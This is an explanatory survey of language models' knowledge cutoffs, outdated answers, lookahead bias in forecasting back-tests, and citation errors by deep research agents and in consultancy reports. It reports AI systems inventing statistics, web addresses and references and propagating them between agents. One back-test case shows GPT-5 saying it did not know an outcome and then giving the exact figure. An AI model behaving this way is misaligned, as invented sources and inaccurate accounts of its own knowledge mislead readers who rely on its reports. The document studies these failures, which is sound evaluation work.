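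The perplexity method gives early dates for newer models too. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, applied it to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with training data up to December 2023, and got an estimate of May 2019. However, a model can be best at predicting the wording of 2019 text and still have learned later facts. The researchers also checked which verb the model predicted after phrases such as "In 2022 there", and found that it switched from the past tense to the present or future at 2022. Across 13 models, the verb-tense estimate missed the true cutoff by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for perplexity.

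Questions about events with known dates test more directly what a model can answer. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates at which the answers suddenly got worse. Claude Sonnet 4 had two such dates. Its average score, out of 2, was 1.25 for events before February 2023, 0.93 for events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 for later ones. Its stated cutoff of January 2025 is therefore about right as an end date, but its coverage became thinner almost two years earlier. Some of the first drop may reflect caution, because the share of questions the model declined also rose from 29% to 47%.

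For *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. They fitted a curve to each model's monthly accuracy that starts high, declines and then stays low, and took the first month at the low level as the boundary of the model's knowledge. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached this boundary in June 2026, the same month as its stated cutoff, but its accuracy had started falling in October 2025. A gradual decline is to be expected because people keep writing about an event for months or years afterwards, so text collected in June includes only the first few weeks of what they will write about May.

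How recent a model's knowledge is also depends on the kind of fact. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on exact economic figures, stock prices and interest-rate decisions. Llama 3.3 did no better than chance on those from after mid-2021, although Pęzik and colleagues found that its knowledge of news extended to October 2023.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured cutoff | Source of measurement |
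|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 (January 2025 for some fields) | March 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 (partial) and December 2024 | Pęzik and colleagues |
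| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | October 2023 for news | Pęzik and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | mid-2021 for financial facts | Qian and colleagues |

The two OpenAI models had some knowledge of events after their stated cutoffs, though the date for Sol is uncertain by about three months. Asking a model for its own cutoff is less reliable than reading the developer's documentation. Grok 4 gave a date a year before its stated cutoff, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, although its stated cutoff was in mid-2024.

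Tests of current knowledge go out of date too. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that between 24% and 64% of the time-sensitive questions in the test sets it examined had outdated answers by July 2025. Such a test can mark a model wrong for giving the current answer.

### A director who changed shortly before the cutoff

A model can give an outdated answer because its training text mentions that answer far more often than the current one. Suppose Ruiz ran the plant for five years, and ten new web pages a month named its director. By the time she left, 600 pages named her. Her successor, Piet Hansen, took over three months before the model's cutoff, so 30 pages name him. If the crawler has reached only half of those 30, and the web snapshots contain an average of two copies of each older page, the training text has 1,200 mentions of Ruiz and 15 of Hansen.

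A model that answered in proportion to these counts would name Hansen about 1.2% of the time. Even if there were no extra copies and no pages were missing, it would name him only 4.8% of the time. At ten pages a month, Hansen would have to stay for five years to reach an equal count.

Adding a date to the question changes which pages matter. Perhaps 20 pages in the training text refer to the last three months, of which 15 name Hansen and 5 are old directories that still name Ruiz. A model that relied on those pages would name Hansen 75% of the time.

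Language models sometimes favor an outdated answer even when they can produce the newer one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, collected 8,746 changes of office, including heads of state, chief executives and sports coaches. They tested four small open models without post-training and kept only the changes for which a model could produce the new name when given a date. When the question had no date, the models still favored the old name in 4% to 10% of these cases, depending on the model. Adding a one-line date prefix recovered the new name in 61% to 81% of the cases where a model had favored the old one. The researchers suggest that models favor the old names because those names appear more often in the training text, but they tested this only indirectly.

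Models are sometimes more accurate on newer information than on older information. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that models' accuracy on superseded medical guidelines was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current ones. A guideline that was in force for some time before the training cutoff may have been written about extensively, unlike a director appointed three months before the cutoff.

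On July 1, 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, which changed thousands of addresses. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models and counted a model as knowing about the reform if it gave the correct new province for at least half of the affected addresses when the question mentioned the reform. At least 20 models passed. But when the question didn't mention the reform or a date, 14 of the 20 gave only the new province at most 11% of the time. Adding a date raised this to as much as 100%. The addresses in these questions included the old province, which made it easy to copy, so the problem may be smaller for other kinds of question.

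### When a document contradicts the model's memory

Retrieval can supply the current answer, but the document may conflict with what the model learned in training. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested such conflicts with 1,294 questions and documents in which the answer had been altered. When the model's memory was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When only the document was right, both followed it about 90% of the time.

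Models were less likely to accept a document if they were confident in their own answer or if the altered figure was extreme. For example, GPT-4o answered from memory that the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation was 20 mg. It changed its answer when the document gave the correct figure of 30 mg or a false figure of 45 mg, but it kept its answer of 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg.

More recent models can follow false context even more often. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%. These rates aren't directly comparable with those in ClashEval, partly because they include questions that the models couldn't answer correctly from memory.

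If the model had answered the question earlier in the conversation, the rates fell to 85% for Claude and 84% for GPT-5.5. They fell further, to 72% and 71%, for the third of questions about the best-known subjects. The instructions had the largest effect. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, Claude adopted the false answer 8% of the time and GPT-5.5 6%. The open-weight models followed this instruction less well. Llama 4 Maverick adopted the false answer 51% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71%.

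This deference is useful when the document is newer than the model's knowledge, and harmful when the search returns an unreliable page. But most of Jeripity Venkata's questions were about facts that never change, such as who wrote a book. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents had the least influence on models' answers about facts that change over time or are in dispute. Whether a fact was of this kind predicted a model's resistance to the document better than the fact's popularity did. Models may therefore defer less to documents on the facts most likely to be out of date.

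A search may also return old and new pages together. Phan and Nguyen gave models passages from before and after the Vietnamese reform. Small models without knowledge of the reform gave outdated answers to 14% to 30% of the questions, compared with 0% to 5% for five models with that knowledge. Those five also differed from the small models in size or developer, so their knowledge of the reform may not be the only reason for the gap.

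### Ways to bring answers up to date

Retrieval is usually the most practical remedy, because someone can correct a page or a database entry without changing the model. However, this only works if the model searches when it needs to. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1, without search, whether a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL in factory workers called for action. The model applied less protective US thresholds and didn't mention that the EU had made this level its limit in February 2024. The question doesn't suggest that the answer depends on recent news, so even a model with search might not look it up. *KARLA* (2026) also reports cases in which a model received the updated value and still gave the answer it had memorized.

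Continued training puts new facts into the parameters, so the model can use them without searching. In an experiment in *KARLA*, researchers replaced all the facts about certain entities with those of other entities and trained models on the revised facts. Larger models adapted faster, but all of them needed hundreds of training steps. Training on new text can also damage what a model learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Pęzik and colleagues cite this risk and the cost as reasons developers rarely make major updates to a released model.

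Editing methods try to replace a single fact by making a small, targeted change to a model's parameters. The main difficulty is that other facts depend on the edited one, and the edit doesn't necessarily carry over to them. If an edit makes Hansen the director of the Port Ellery plant, the model's answers about who Ruiz works for and who signs the plant's annual report should change too.

Van Adrichem and colleagues found no edit that worked well for both a model's verb tenses and its direct answers, even for a fact as basic as the current year. They edited eight models to change the year at which their verbs switched from past to present or future. These edits moved the switch to within six years of the target, but hardly affected the year the models gave when asked directly. Edits aimed at the direct question worked for that question but did not work well for verb tense.

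Ordinary training leaves similar gaps. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right new province for all 29 Vietnamese provinces that had merged into one with a different name, without any hint about the reform. But when Phan and Nguyen asked which new ward an old ward belonged to, it was right only 65% of the time, even though they mentioned the reform. GPT-6 also got all the provinces right, but only 40% of the wards.

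Stating today's date is the easiest remedy, but it can only bring out facts the model has already learned. Where the date appears also matters. When Phan and Nguyen put it in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) and turned reasoning off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province for 68% to 100% of the addresses. When the models could reason and the question itself began with "as of" and the date, 7 of 8 never gave the old province alone. This follow-up covered just 80 addresses, with one run per model.

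Van Adrichem and colleagues found a similarly partial effect when prompts stated a different year. When asked directly, the models gave that year in 94.6% of cases, but their use of tenses shifted to match it in only 1.7%.

For a factual report, it therefore seems best to retrieve dated documents and to put the date in each question, not only in the system prompt. Continued training is more useful when a whole subject has changed. The evidence for editing single facts in a model is weak.

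### Hindsight in back-tests

Knowledge that is too recent can also spoil an analysis. Analysts often evaluate a forecasting method with a back-test, in which they apply the method to past data and compare its forecasts with what happened. If the outcomes are in a model's training text, the model may recall them instead of forecasting. Suppose a model is tested on whether share prices will rise. If it remembers the outcome in 30% of cases and forecasts 55% of the rest correctly, it will score 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 68.5%, which would make its slight skill look excellent.

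Qian and colleagues tested whether instructions can prevent this, using 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026. To measure knowledge, they counted only 1,340, leaving out figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. Each question offered three or four possible answers, and random guessing would score about 27%. GPT-5 got 76% right, but when asked whether it knew each answer, it answered yes for only 38%.

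The researchers then added an instruction such as "Assume that today is May 31, 2023" and asked for a prediction. The share of answers in which GPT-5 wrote that it already knew the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed, from 76% to 75%. For example, with the date set to December 31, 2020, it wrote that it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then gave the exact price, $55.51, as its prediction.

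Keeping only the facts that a model labels as unknown doesn't solve the problem either. GPT-5 still got 75% of those facts right when they dated from before its knowledge cutoff, compared with 33% for later facts.

How much hindsight distorts the results depends on the task. In FinCutBench, Li and colleagues asked models to recall companies' earnings per share. GPT-5.6 Sol was right or close 87% of the time for results published before its knowledge began to fade, and 31% for results published after its knowledge boundary. But when four models had to forecast earnings from documents available at the time, their errors did not clearly increase more after the boundary than those of an older model given the same questions. The four models' rankings of US stocks and funds got worse relative to the older model's, while their rankings of Chinese ones showed no clear change. For three of the models,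 the ranking comparison had only three months of data after the boundary.

The effect on apparent profits can be large. In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li, Wang and Ma (2026) developed a method that reduces the influence of remembered outcomes while a model generates its answer. They tested it on five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters that traded shares of five very large companies. It lowered the most affected model's back-tested returns by an average of 67.1%.

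*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a way to check existing forecasts for this bias. The method estimates how strongly a model recalls each outcome, then tests whether its forecasts are more closely tied to the real outcomes where recall is stronger. For Llama 3.3, this relationship disappeared after the stated cutoff of December 2023, and recall dropped sharply in the following year.

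That result complicates the advice from Qian and colleagues to start a back-test after a model's measured knowledge boundary. They measured a boundary of mid-2021 for Llama 3.3, but the model may still have memorized whether a share price rose or fell in 2022 or 2023, even though it could no longer pick out the exact price. An analyst should therefore measure the boundary on the same kind of outcome that the back-test uses.

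*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends the model's release date as a safer starting point, because the parameters normally don't change after that. But a new model then has only a few months of usable history, often too little to distinguish skill from luck.

Models trained only on text up to a fixed date should allow much longer back-tests. Qian and colleagues tested three families of this kind, TiMaGPT, ChronoGPT and DatedGPT, with training cutoffs between 2014 and 2022. The models scored between 25% and 30% on facts from both before and after their cutoffs, which is close to chance. The scores showed no sign that later facts had leaked into the training data, but they also showed that the models had learned little about the period before their cutoffs. With at most 1.5 billion parameters, these models are too small to show how well a capable model with a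 strict cutoff would forecast.

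## Errors in reports written with web search

A deep research agent searches the web in many steps and writes a long report with citations. Searching gives it facts that its model never learned, and the citations let readers check the report. But the text goes through several rewrites between the web page and the report, and each rewrite can lose or add information. Most tests compare a report with the pages it cites, so they measure errors introduced by rewriting but miss false claims copied accurately from a page.

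### From a question to a cited report

Suppose someone asks an agent whether small coastal towns should build desalination plants, and the agent uses Port Ellery as one of its cases.

The agent starts with a plan that splits the request into smaller questions. If none of them is about subsidies, the agent will probably miss that the government began subsidising household water in 2021, and later steps are unlikely to correct the omission. MS-Agent, one of three open-source systems that Hirsch, Wan and colleagues examined in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), writes its plan before searching, so the plan can draw only on what the model learned in training.

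Next, the agent searches and gets back titles, addresses and short excerpts. It has to decide which pages to open and when it has seen enough. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined agents' step-by-step logs and found that the agents often wrote vague queries, relied on the excerpts without opening the page, or stopped too early. On one set of 100 search tasks, an agent running on GPT-5 mini stopped too early in 75, although it still got 41 answers right.

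The agent then cannot read some of the pages. On another set of tasks, an agent running on the model MiroThinker-30B took 4,666 steps, and websites' defenses against automated visitors blocked 392 of them. PDF files can also be an obstacle. If the water board publishes its annual report only as a PDF, the agent may have to rely on a newspaper's summary.

An agent can't keep hundreds of pages in its context, so it takes notes. A note may drop the date, unit or condition attached to a figure. For example, if a page gives a plant's output on a summer day, the note may keep the number but omit the season. Agents also overlook evidence they already have. MiroThinker-30B failed to use useful evidence available to it in 18 of 100 tasks in one set.

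When an agent combines its notes, it has to notice where sources conflict and decide which to trust. For example, a contractor may put a plant's cost at €80 million while the town's accounts put it at €110 million. Sections of the report can also contradict each other. In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, a test of investment reports, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues at JPMorganChase (2026) describe a report that assumed revenue growth of 8% a year while its own table implied about 10%. They suspect agents work on the sections in parallel and don't reconcile them afterwards.

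When the notes lack something the outline calls for, such as a plant's running costs, the model may fill the gap from memory or make something up. Yu and colleagues found statements without support in the retrieved pages in 25 of 100 reports by Open Deep Research, which ran on GPT-5, and in 80 of 100 by Step Deep Research, which ran on Step-3.5-Flash. GPT-5 also judged the reports, which might have favored the agent built on it, but probably not by enough to explain such a large gap. Open Deep Research's more common problem was drifting away from what the user had asked for, which it did in 51 of its 100 reports.

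Finally, the agent attaches citations. It can leave one out, attach the wrong page or write an address that never existed.

### Tracing an error to the agent that made it

Many deep research systems consist of several agents that pass text to one another. In the systems Hirsch and colleagues studied, a searcher condenses the pages a search returns, a researcher turns this material into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the report. One of these systems, MS-Agent, also has a reporter that drafts the chapters.

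The tracing starts from a sentence in the final report that lacks citation support. A language model compares the sentence with everything the orchestrator had received from the other agents. It checks for four mistakes:

- The sentence goes beyond the orchestrator's inputs. Hirsch and colleagues count only this as a hallucination.
- The sentence relies on an input that had no citation.
- The input had a citation, but the sentence has none.
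- The sentence cites only some of the sources it needs.

If the orchestrator made none of these mistakes, the procedure repeats the comparison for the agent that wrote the supporting passage. It continues backward this way until it reaches a mistake or a web page.

The researchers did this for 20 research questions. They also tested a sample of each agent's sentences, whether or not those sentences affected the final report.

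| System | Agent | Model | Sampled sentences with a mistake | Share of final-report errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q | Searcher (summaries) | Tavily search service | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | GPT-5 | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | GPT-5 mini | 46.6% | 0% |
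| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% | 100% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% | 0% |

In AI-Q, a system from Nvidia, 84.7% of the errors in final reports were traced to the orchestrator, although the researcher made mistakes more than twice as often. This is partly because many of the researcher's notes never reach the report, and partly because the tracing method works backwards and stops at the first mistake it finds. If the researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the error is attributed only to the orchestrator. A perfect orchestrator would therefore probably remove fewer than 84.7% of the errors.

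Many of the unsupported sentences may still be true, because the test only checks whether the cited pages support them. In AI-Q's reports, the cited pages supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation. About 31% of the errors were hallucinations and the rest were citation mistakes, so roughly 13% of all sentences that needed a citation were hallucinated. MS-Agent did much worse on citations, with only 28.5% of sentences supported, but only about 11% of its errors were hallucinations. That is about 8% of sentences, fewer than in AI-Q's reports. Some of MS-Agent's citations pointed to the system's internal notes, which mean nothing to a reader.

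TrajectoryKit, which uses a small model throughout, had support for only 7.1% of its sentences, and 95% of its errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often cited a real page for a made-up statistic. Hirsch and colleagues think the model's strength matters more than how the agents are arranged, though they didn't test this by swapping models.

Errors from early steps can be especially hard to spot. In one case, the search service's summary included a claim that a new US Space Force office would share its tracking data with NASA and others, which none of the retrieved pages mentioned. The researcher repeated the claim with links to real articles, and the orchestrator shortened it but kept the links. In another case, a researcher invented a procedure for scheduling cloud servers, including commands that don't exist. The orchestrator reduced it to a vague sentence about scheduled limits,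 which looks more plausible than the commands did.

The agents that condensed one page at a time had the lowest error rates, between 0.9% and 14.9%. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave AI-Q's orchestrator the original excerpts instead of the researcher's notes. Separately, they added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions telling it not to use information without a citation. On 50 questions, each change raised the share of supported sentences from about 65% to 70%. The standard errors are 3 to 4 percentage points, so the true gain could be considerably smaller or larger.

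The tracing itself is also imprecise. On 50 sentences that people had labeled, the automated procedure chose the same label 76% of the time.

### Three tests of a citation

A citation can fail because the link doesn't exist, because the page is about something else, or because the page is relevant but doesn't support the claim. In an example from Haque and colleagues, a report correctly put the value of Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys at about $35 billion, but cited a press release at an invented address. Another report gave the number of Amazon shares correctly and cited a real article about Amazon's quarterly results, but the article doesn't mention the number of shares.

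A third example contains a real factual error. A report stated that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority had accepted commitments from Amazon about its marketplace in February 2024 and closed its investigation. It cited the government's own page on the case. The link works and the page is plainly relevant, so the citation passes two of the tests. To check for support, one has to split the sentence into its parts:

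- The authority accepted commitments from Amazon. The page's timetable confirms this.
- It closed the investigation. The timetable confirms this too.
- Both things happened in February 2024. The timetable gives the date as 3 November.

The timetable entry shows no year, but its month rules out February. A reader who clicked on the link would find the right regulator, company and outcome, and could easily miss the date. The error could have occurred at several steps. For example, a note might have recorded the outcome without the date, leaving the model to fill it in, or the agent might have taken the date from an unrelated page.

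Haque and colleagues checked this kind of support in reports on 25 large US companies by four commercial agents, which ran on 2025 models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The cited pages supported 86% of claims in OpenAI's reports, 76% in Perplexity's, 70% in Gemini's and 53% in Grok's. When the agents followed a different firm's report template, Gemini's figure fell to 45%, mostly because 43% of its claims now had links that were too general, kept changing or wouldn't open.

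### Links that never existed

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether cited links exist. Their software requested each address and, if that failed, looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. An archived copy meant that the dead link had once led to a real page, and if there was no copy, the page probably never existed.

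Across ten models and agents, 5% to 18% of the cited links didn't open, and 3% to 13% had probably never existed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest rates, with 18.5% dead and 13.3% probably invented, and it also cited the most links, at 113 per request. Of the links cited by OpenAI's deep research agent, 10.1% were dead, but only 3.5% were probably invented. None of the dead links from four other OpenAI models had an archived copy, which suggests that the models invented them rather than taking them from search results.

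Rao and colleagues report that deep research agents invent web addresses more often than models that do a simpler search (10.7% compared with 4.8%). But the comparison includes only two deep research agents, and Gemini supplied nearly three-quarters of their addresses. OpenAI's agent invented addresses less often than the average for simpler systems, so the difference probably has more to do with Gemini than with deep research.

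They also describe their rates of invented links as lower bounds, partly because they left out pages that blocked their software. But some real pages will count as invented because they disappeared before the archive saved a copy. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

In a second test, three newer models answered questions from experts in 32 fields, and 8.2% of the 168,021 web addresses they cited didn't open. The rate varied by field. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in medicine.

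Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave the three models a tool that checks links and let them correct their answers to 435 of the questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, but most of those sampled worked in an ordinary browser. For GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, 7.5% of links were still dead because it kept proposing ones the tool had already flagged.

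### Real pages that don't support the claim

A working link doesn't show that the page is relevant or supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified* (May 2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC applied all three tests to 14 models working as deep research agents on 130 questions. Software extracted each claim and its citation, fetched the page, and had a language model judge relevance and support. The table shows a selection of the results.

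| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For all the commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the linked pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Someone who spot-checks a report by clicking on a few links would therefore overestimate how well its sources support it. Newer models weren't always better, as the two Claude Opus models show.

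Onweller and colleagues call the last column "factual accuracy", but it measures only whether the cited page supports the claim, so a true statement with the wrong citation fails. The figures may also be too low, because the software applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences that have no citation of their own, and the citation may be for only the last one.

### Whether more searching helps

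*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models with and without search on 950 questions about legal cases, scientific research, medical guidelines and programming. After the tested model's first answer, another model asked two follow-up questions. Each prompt included an instruction for the tested model to cite its sources.

In the first three fields, the hallucination rate is the share of sampled claims whose source doesn't exist or doesn't support them. The judge, also a language model, can fetch whole documents, including PDFs, to check this. In programming, the rate is the share of answers containing an invented software package, function or similar. The table gives the rates for the two models tested both ways, as of February 2026.

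| Field | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Web search halved Claude's average error rate and cut GPT-5.2's by nearly a third. However, with search, Claude did slightly worse in programming and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse in law. The overall gain is large partly because the models had to cite from memory without search, which is very hard.

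Search was better at preventing invented references than at ensuring that sources supported the claims. On research questions, search reduced the share of claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. But even with search, the content of 29.5% of Claude's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's lacked support. Fan and colleagues point out that the models couldn't open PDFs directly from search results. This probably explains part of the difference between the models, because GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude cited more encyclopedic pages.

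So some searching is usually better than none. Onweller and colleagues tested whether more searching is better still by varying how many tool calls (searches and similar requests) an agent could make. The table shows how often the cited pages supported the claims.

| Tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
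| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

As the number of calls rose from 2 to 150, support fell by an average of 42 percentage points, while at least 92% of links still worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, in which an agent becomes more likely to mix up pages as it collects more of them.

This is plausible, and it fits the mistakes that Hirsch and colleagues found when agents combined several pages. But an agent that searches more may write a longer report with more specific claims, which are harder to support. The share of claims that are supported could then fall even if the number of supported claims rises. The starting percentages may also be based on very few claims. For example, 11 supported claims out of 14 would give the 78.6% for GPT-5.4. The evidence is strong enough to cast doubt on the idea that more searching makes citations more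 reliable, but it doesn't show how much harm more searching does.

### Judging whole answers and reports

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Serious sourcing problems were the most common, appearing in 31% of answers, and 20% had major inaccuracies, such as made-up details or outdated information. These figures are shares of whole answers, so they should be higher than error rates for single claims.

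Most of the models in these studies are at least several months old, and newer ones probably do better. The Next Web (2026) reported in September that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had fallen from 12.2% to 4.2%. But a low hallucination rate doesn't guarantee that the pages a model cites support its claims.

A report can support its claims well and still be weak analysis. Haque and colleagues also compared the four agents' investment reports with reports by professional analysts. GPT-5, which had agreed with human experts on 80% of comparisons in a small trial, graded the reports from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). Analysts at one financial firm averaged 2.84. OpenAI's agent had the best-supported claims but averaged 2.02, behind Gemini at 2.31 and Perplexity at 2.12. The analysts' lead was clearest in coherence (3.00 against 2.20 for the best agents) and depth (3.73 against 3.00),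 while Gemini was slightly ahead on the quality of its assumptions (2.00 against 1.91). The agents tended to use the same template for every company and give a single target price, while the analysts also worked out prices for good and bad scenarios. Much of the agents' analysis repeated the reasoning of their sources. The gap was smaller for a second firm, whose analysts averaged 1.96 compared with 1.78 for Gemini.

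### How errors add up

Small error rates add up, so even a very reliable agent will make mistakes in a long report. If a report makes 200 claims and each is 98% likely to be right, the expected number of errors is four. If the errors are independent, the chance of having none is about 1.8%.

The chance of an error-free report depends on whether errors are independent, although the expected number of errors does not. In real reports, errors tend to come in groups. Suppose the 200 claims rest on 50 notes, with four claims per note, and each note has a 2% chance of being wrong, which makes all four of its claims wrong. The expected number of errors is still four, but the chance of an error-free report rises to 0.98^50, or about 36%, and reports with errors contain more than six on average.

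Some evidence indicates that errors group in this way. In HalluHard, between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer reappeared in its later ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that models build on their own earlier mistakes, which remain in the conversation. The invented data-sharing plan at the Space Force spread similarly, from a search summary to a note and then to the report.

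Reliability also varies by subject. If an agent gets 99.5% of claims right in reports on well-documented subjects and 96.5% right in reports on obscure ones, and writes equal numbers of each, its average is still 98%. But about 37% of the reports on well-documented subjects would have no errors, compared with fewer than 0.1% of the reports on obscure ones. An agent's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on an obscure subject, such as a small town's desalination plant.

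Grouping does help a reader who checks a report by hand, because one false claim is a reason to check the others from the same source, and correcting a single note may fix several sentences.

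## Errors in published reports and the checks meant to catch them

In most of the known cases of false references in published reports, someone outside the organization found the errors after publication.

### Consultancies and governments

Deloitte's 237-page report for the Australian government on automated penalties in the welfare system came out in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found up to 20 errors in it, according to ETSII UPM's *When AI «hallucinates»*. The errors included academic works that don't exist and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a model through the Azure OpenAI service, and returned the final payment on its A$440,000 contract.

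That November, the *Independent*, a news outlet in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, reported similar problems in a 526-page health report. The province had paid Deloitte nearly $1.6 million for it. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, describes citations of several nonexistent papers, some attributed to real researchers. One of them, Gail Tomblin Murphy, had worked with only three of her six supposed co-authors. Deloitte said that it had not used AI to write the report but had used it to support "a small number of research citations", which the firm would correct.

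Both times, Deloitte said that the errors didn't affect its findings. But the *Independent* found that some of the Canadian report's conclusions about cost-effectiveness drew on the made-up papers. Those conclusions would need other evidence, so Deloitte's claim about that report is hard to accept without more detail.

GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI writing and fake references, found many of the later cases. In June 2026, its *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined a KPMG report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. Of the KPMG report's 45 citations, five were accurate, 28 had a wrong title or other wrong details, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero also checked whether the 33 traceable sources supported the claims they were cited for. This table combines the two sets of verdicts.

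| Citation | Source supports the claim | Partly supports it | Doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong details (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its claim, while 11 of the faulty ones did. In this report, a correctly written reference was no sign that the claim was right. For example, the report said that the Austrian electricity company Verbund uses AI agents to manage household appliances, but the source, a press release about Verbund's investment in a Swedish start-up, doesn't mention AI agents. The agents mentioned in another source, about the Dutch telecoms company KPN, are human.

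UBS, the UK's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed a KPMG report's claims about them, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*. KPMG withdrew the report, as International Accounting Bulletin reported. EY Canada had recalled one of its own reports in May after an investigation found problems with up to 60% of the references. The EY report also contained a contradiction that a careful reader could have caught without checking any sources. AB magazine points out that the summary put unused loyalty points at US$60–100 billion, while later pages put them at more than US$200 billion.

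The PwC instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, from July 2026, covered four reports by PwC Middle East. Only four references met GPTZero's definition of fake, including a study of air quality in Riyadh that the named journal never published. The unsupported claims were more serious. PwC Middle East stated in one report that Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia used a PwC framework called Citizen Pulse, but none of the cited pages mentions it. GPTZero's conclusion that PwC appears to have hallucinated an entire product goes a little too far, because GPTZero also found evidence that PwC Australia ran surveys under the same name between 2018 and 2023.

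Another PwC report listed 13 million public charging points for electric cars in China, when the correct figure for 2024 was 3.58 million. PwC said it would update a "limited number" of citations but didn't explain how the errors had passed its quality controls, according to Brandsit's *False sources in PwC reports*. Some of the false claims had already spread by then, and GPTZero found Perplexity, ChatGPT and Gemini repeating claims from one of the reports.

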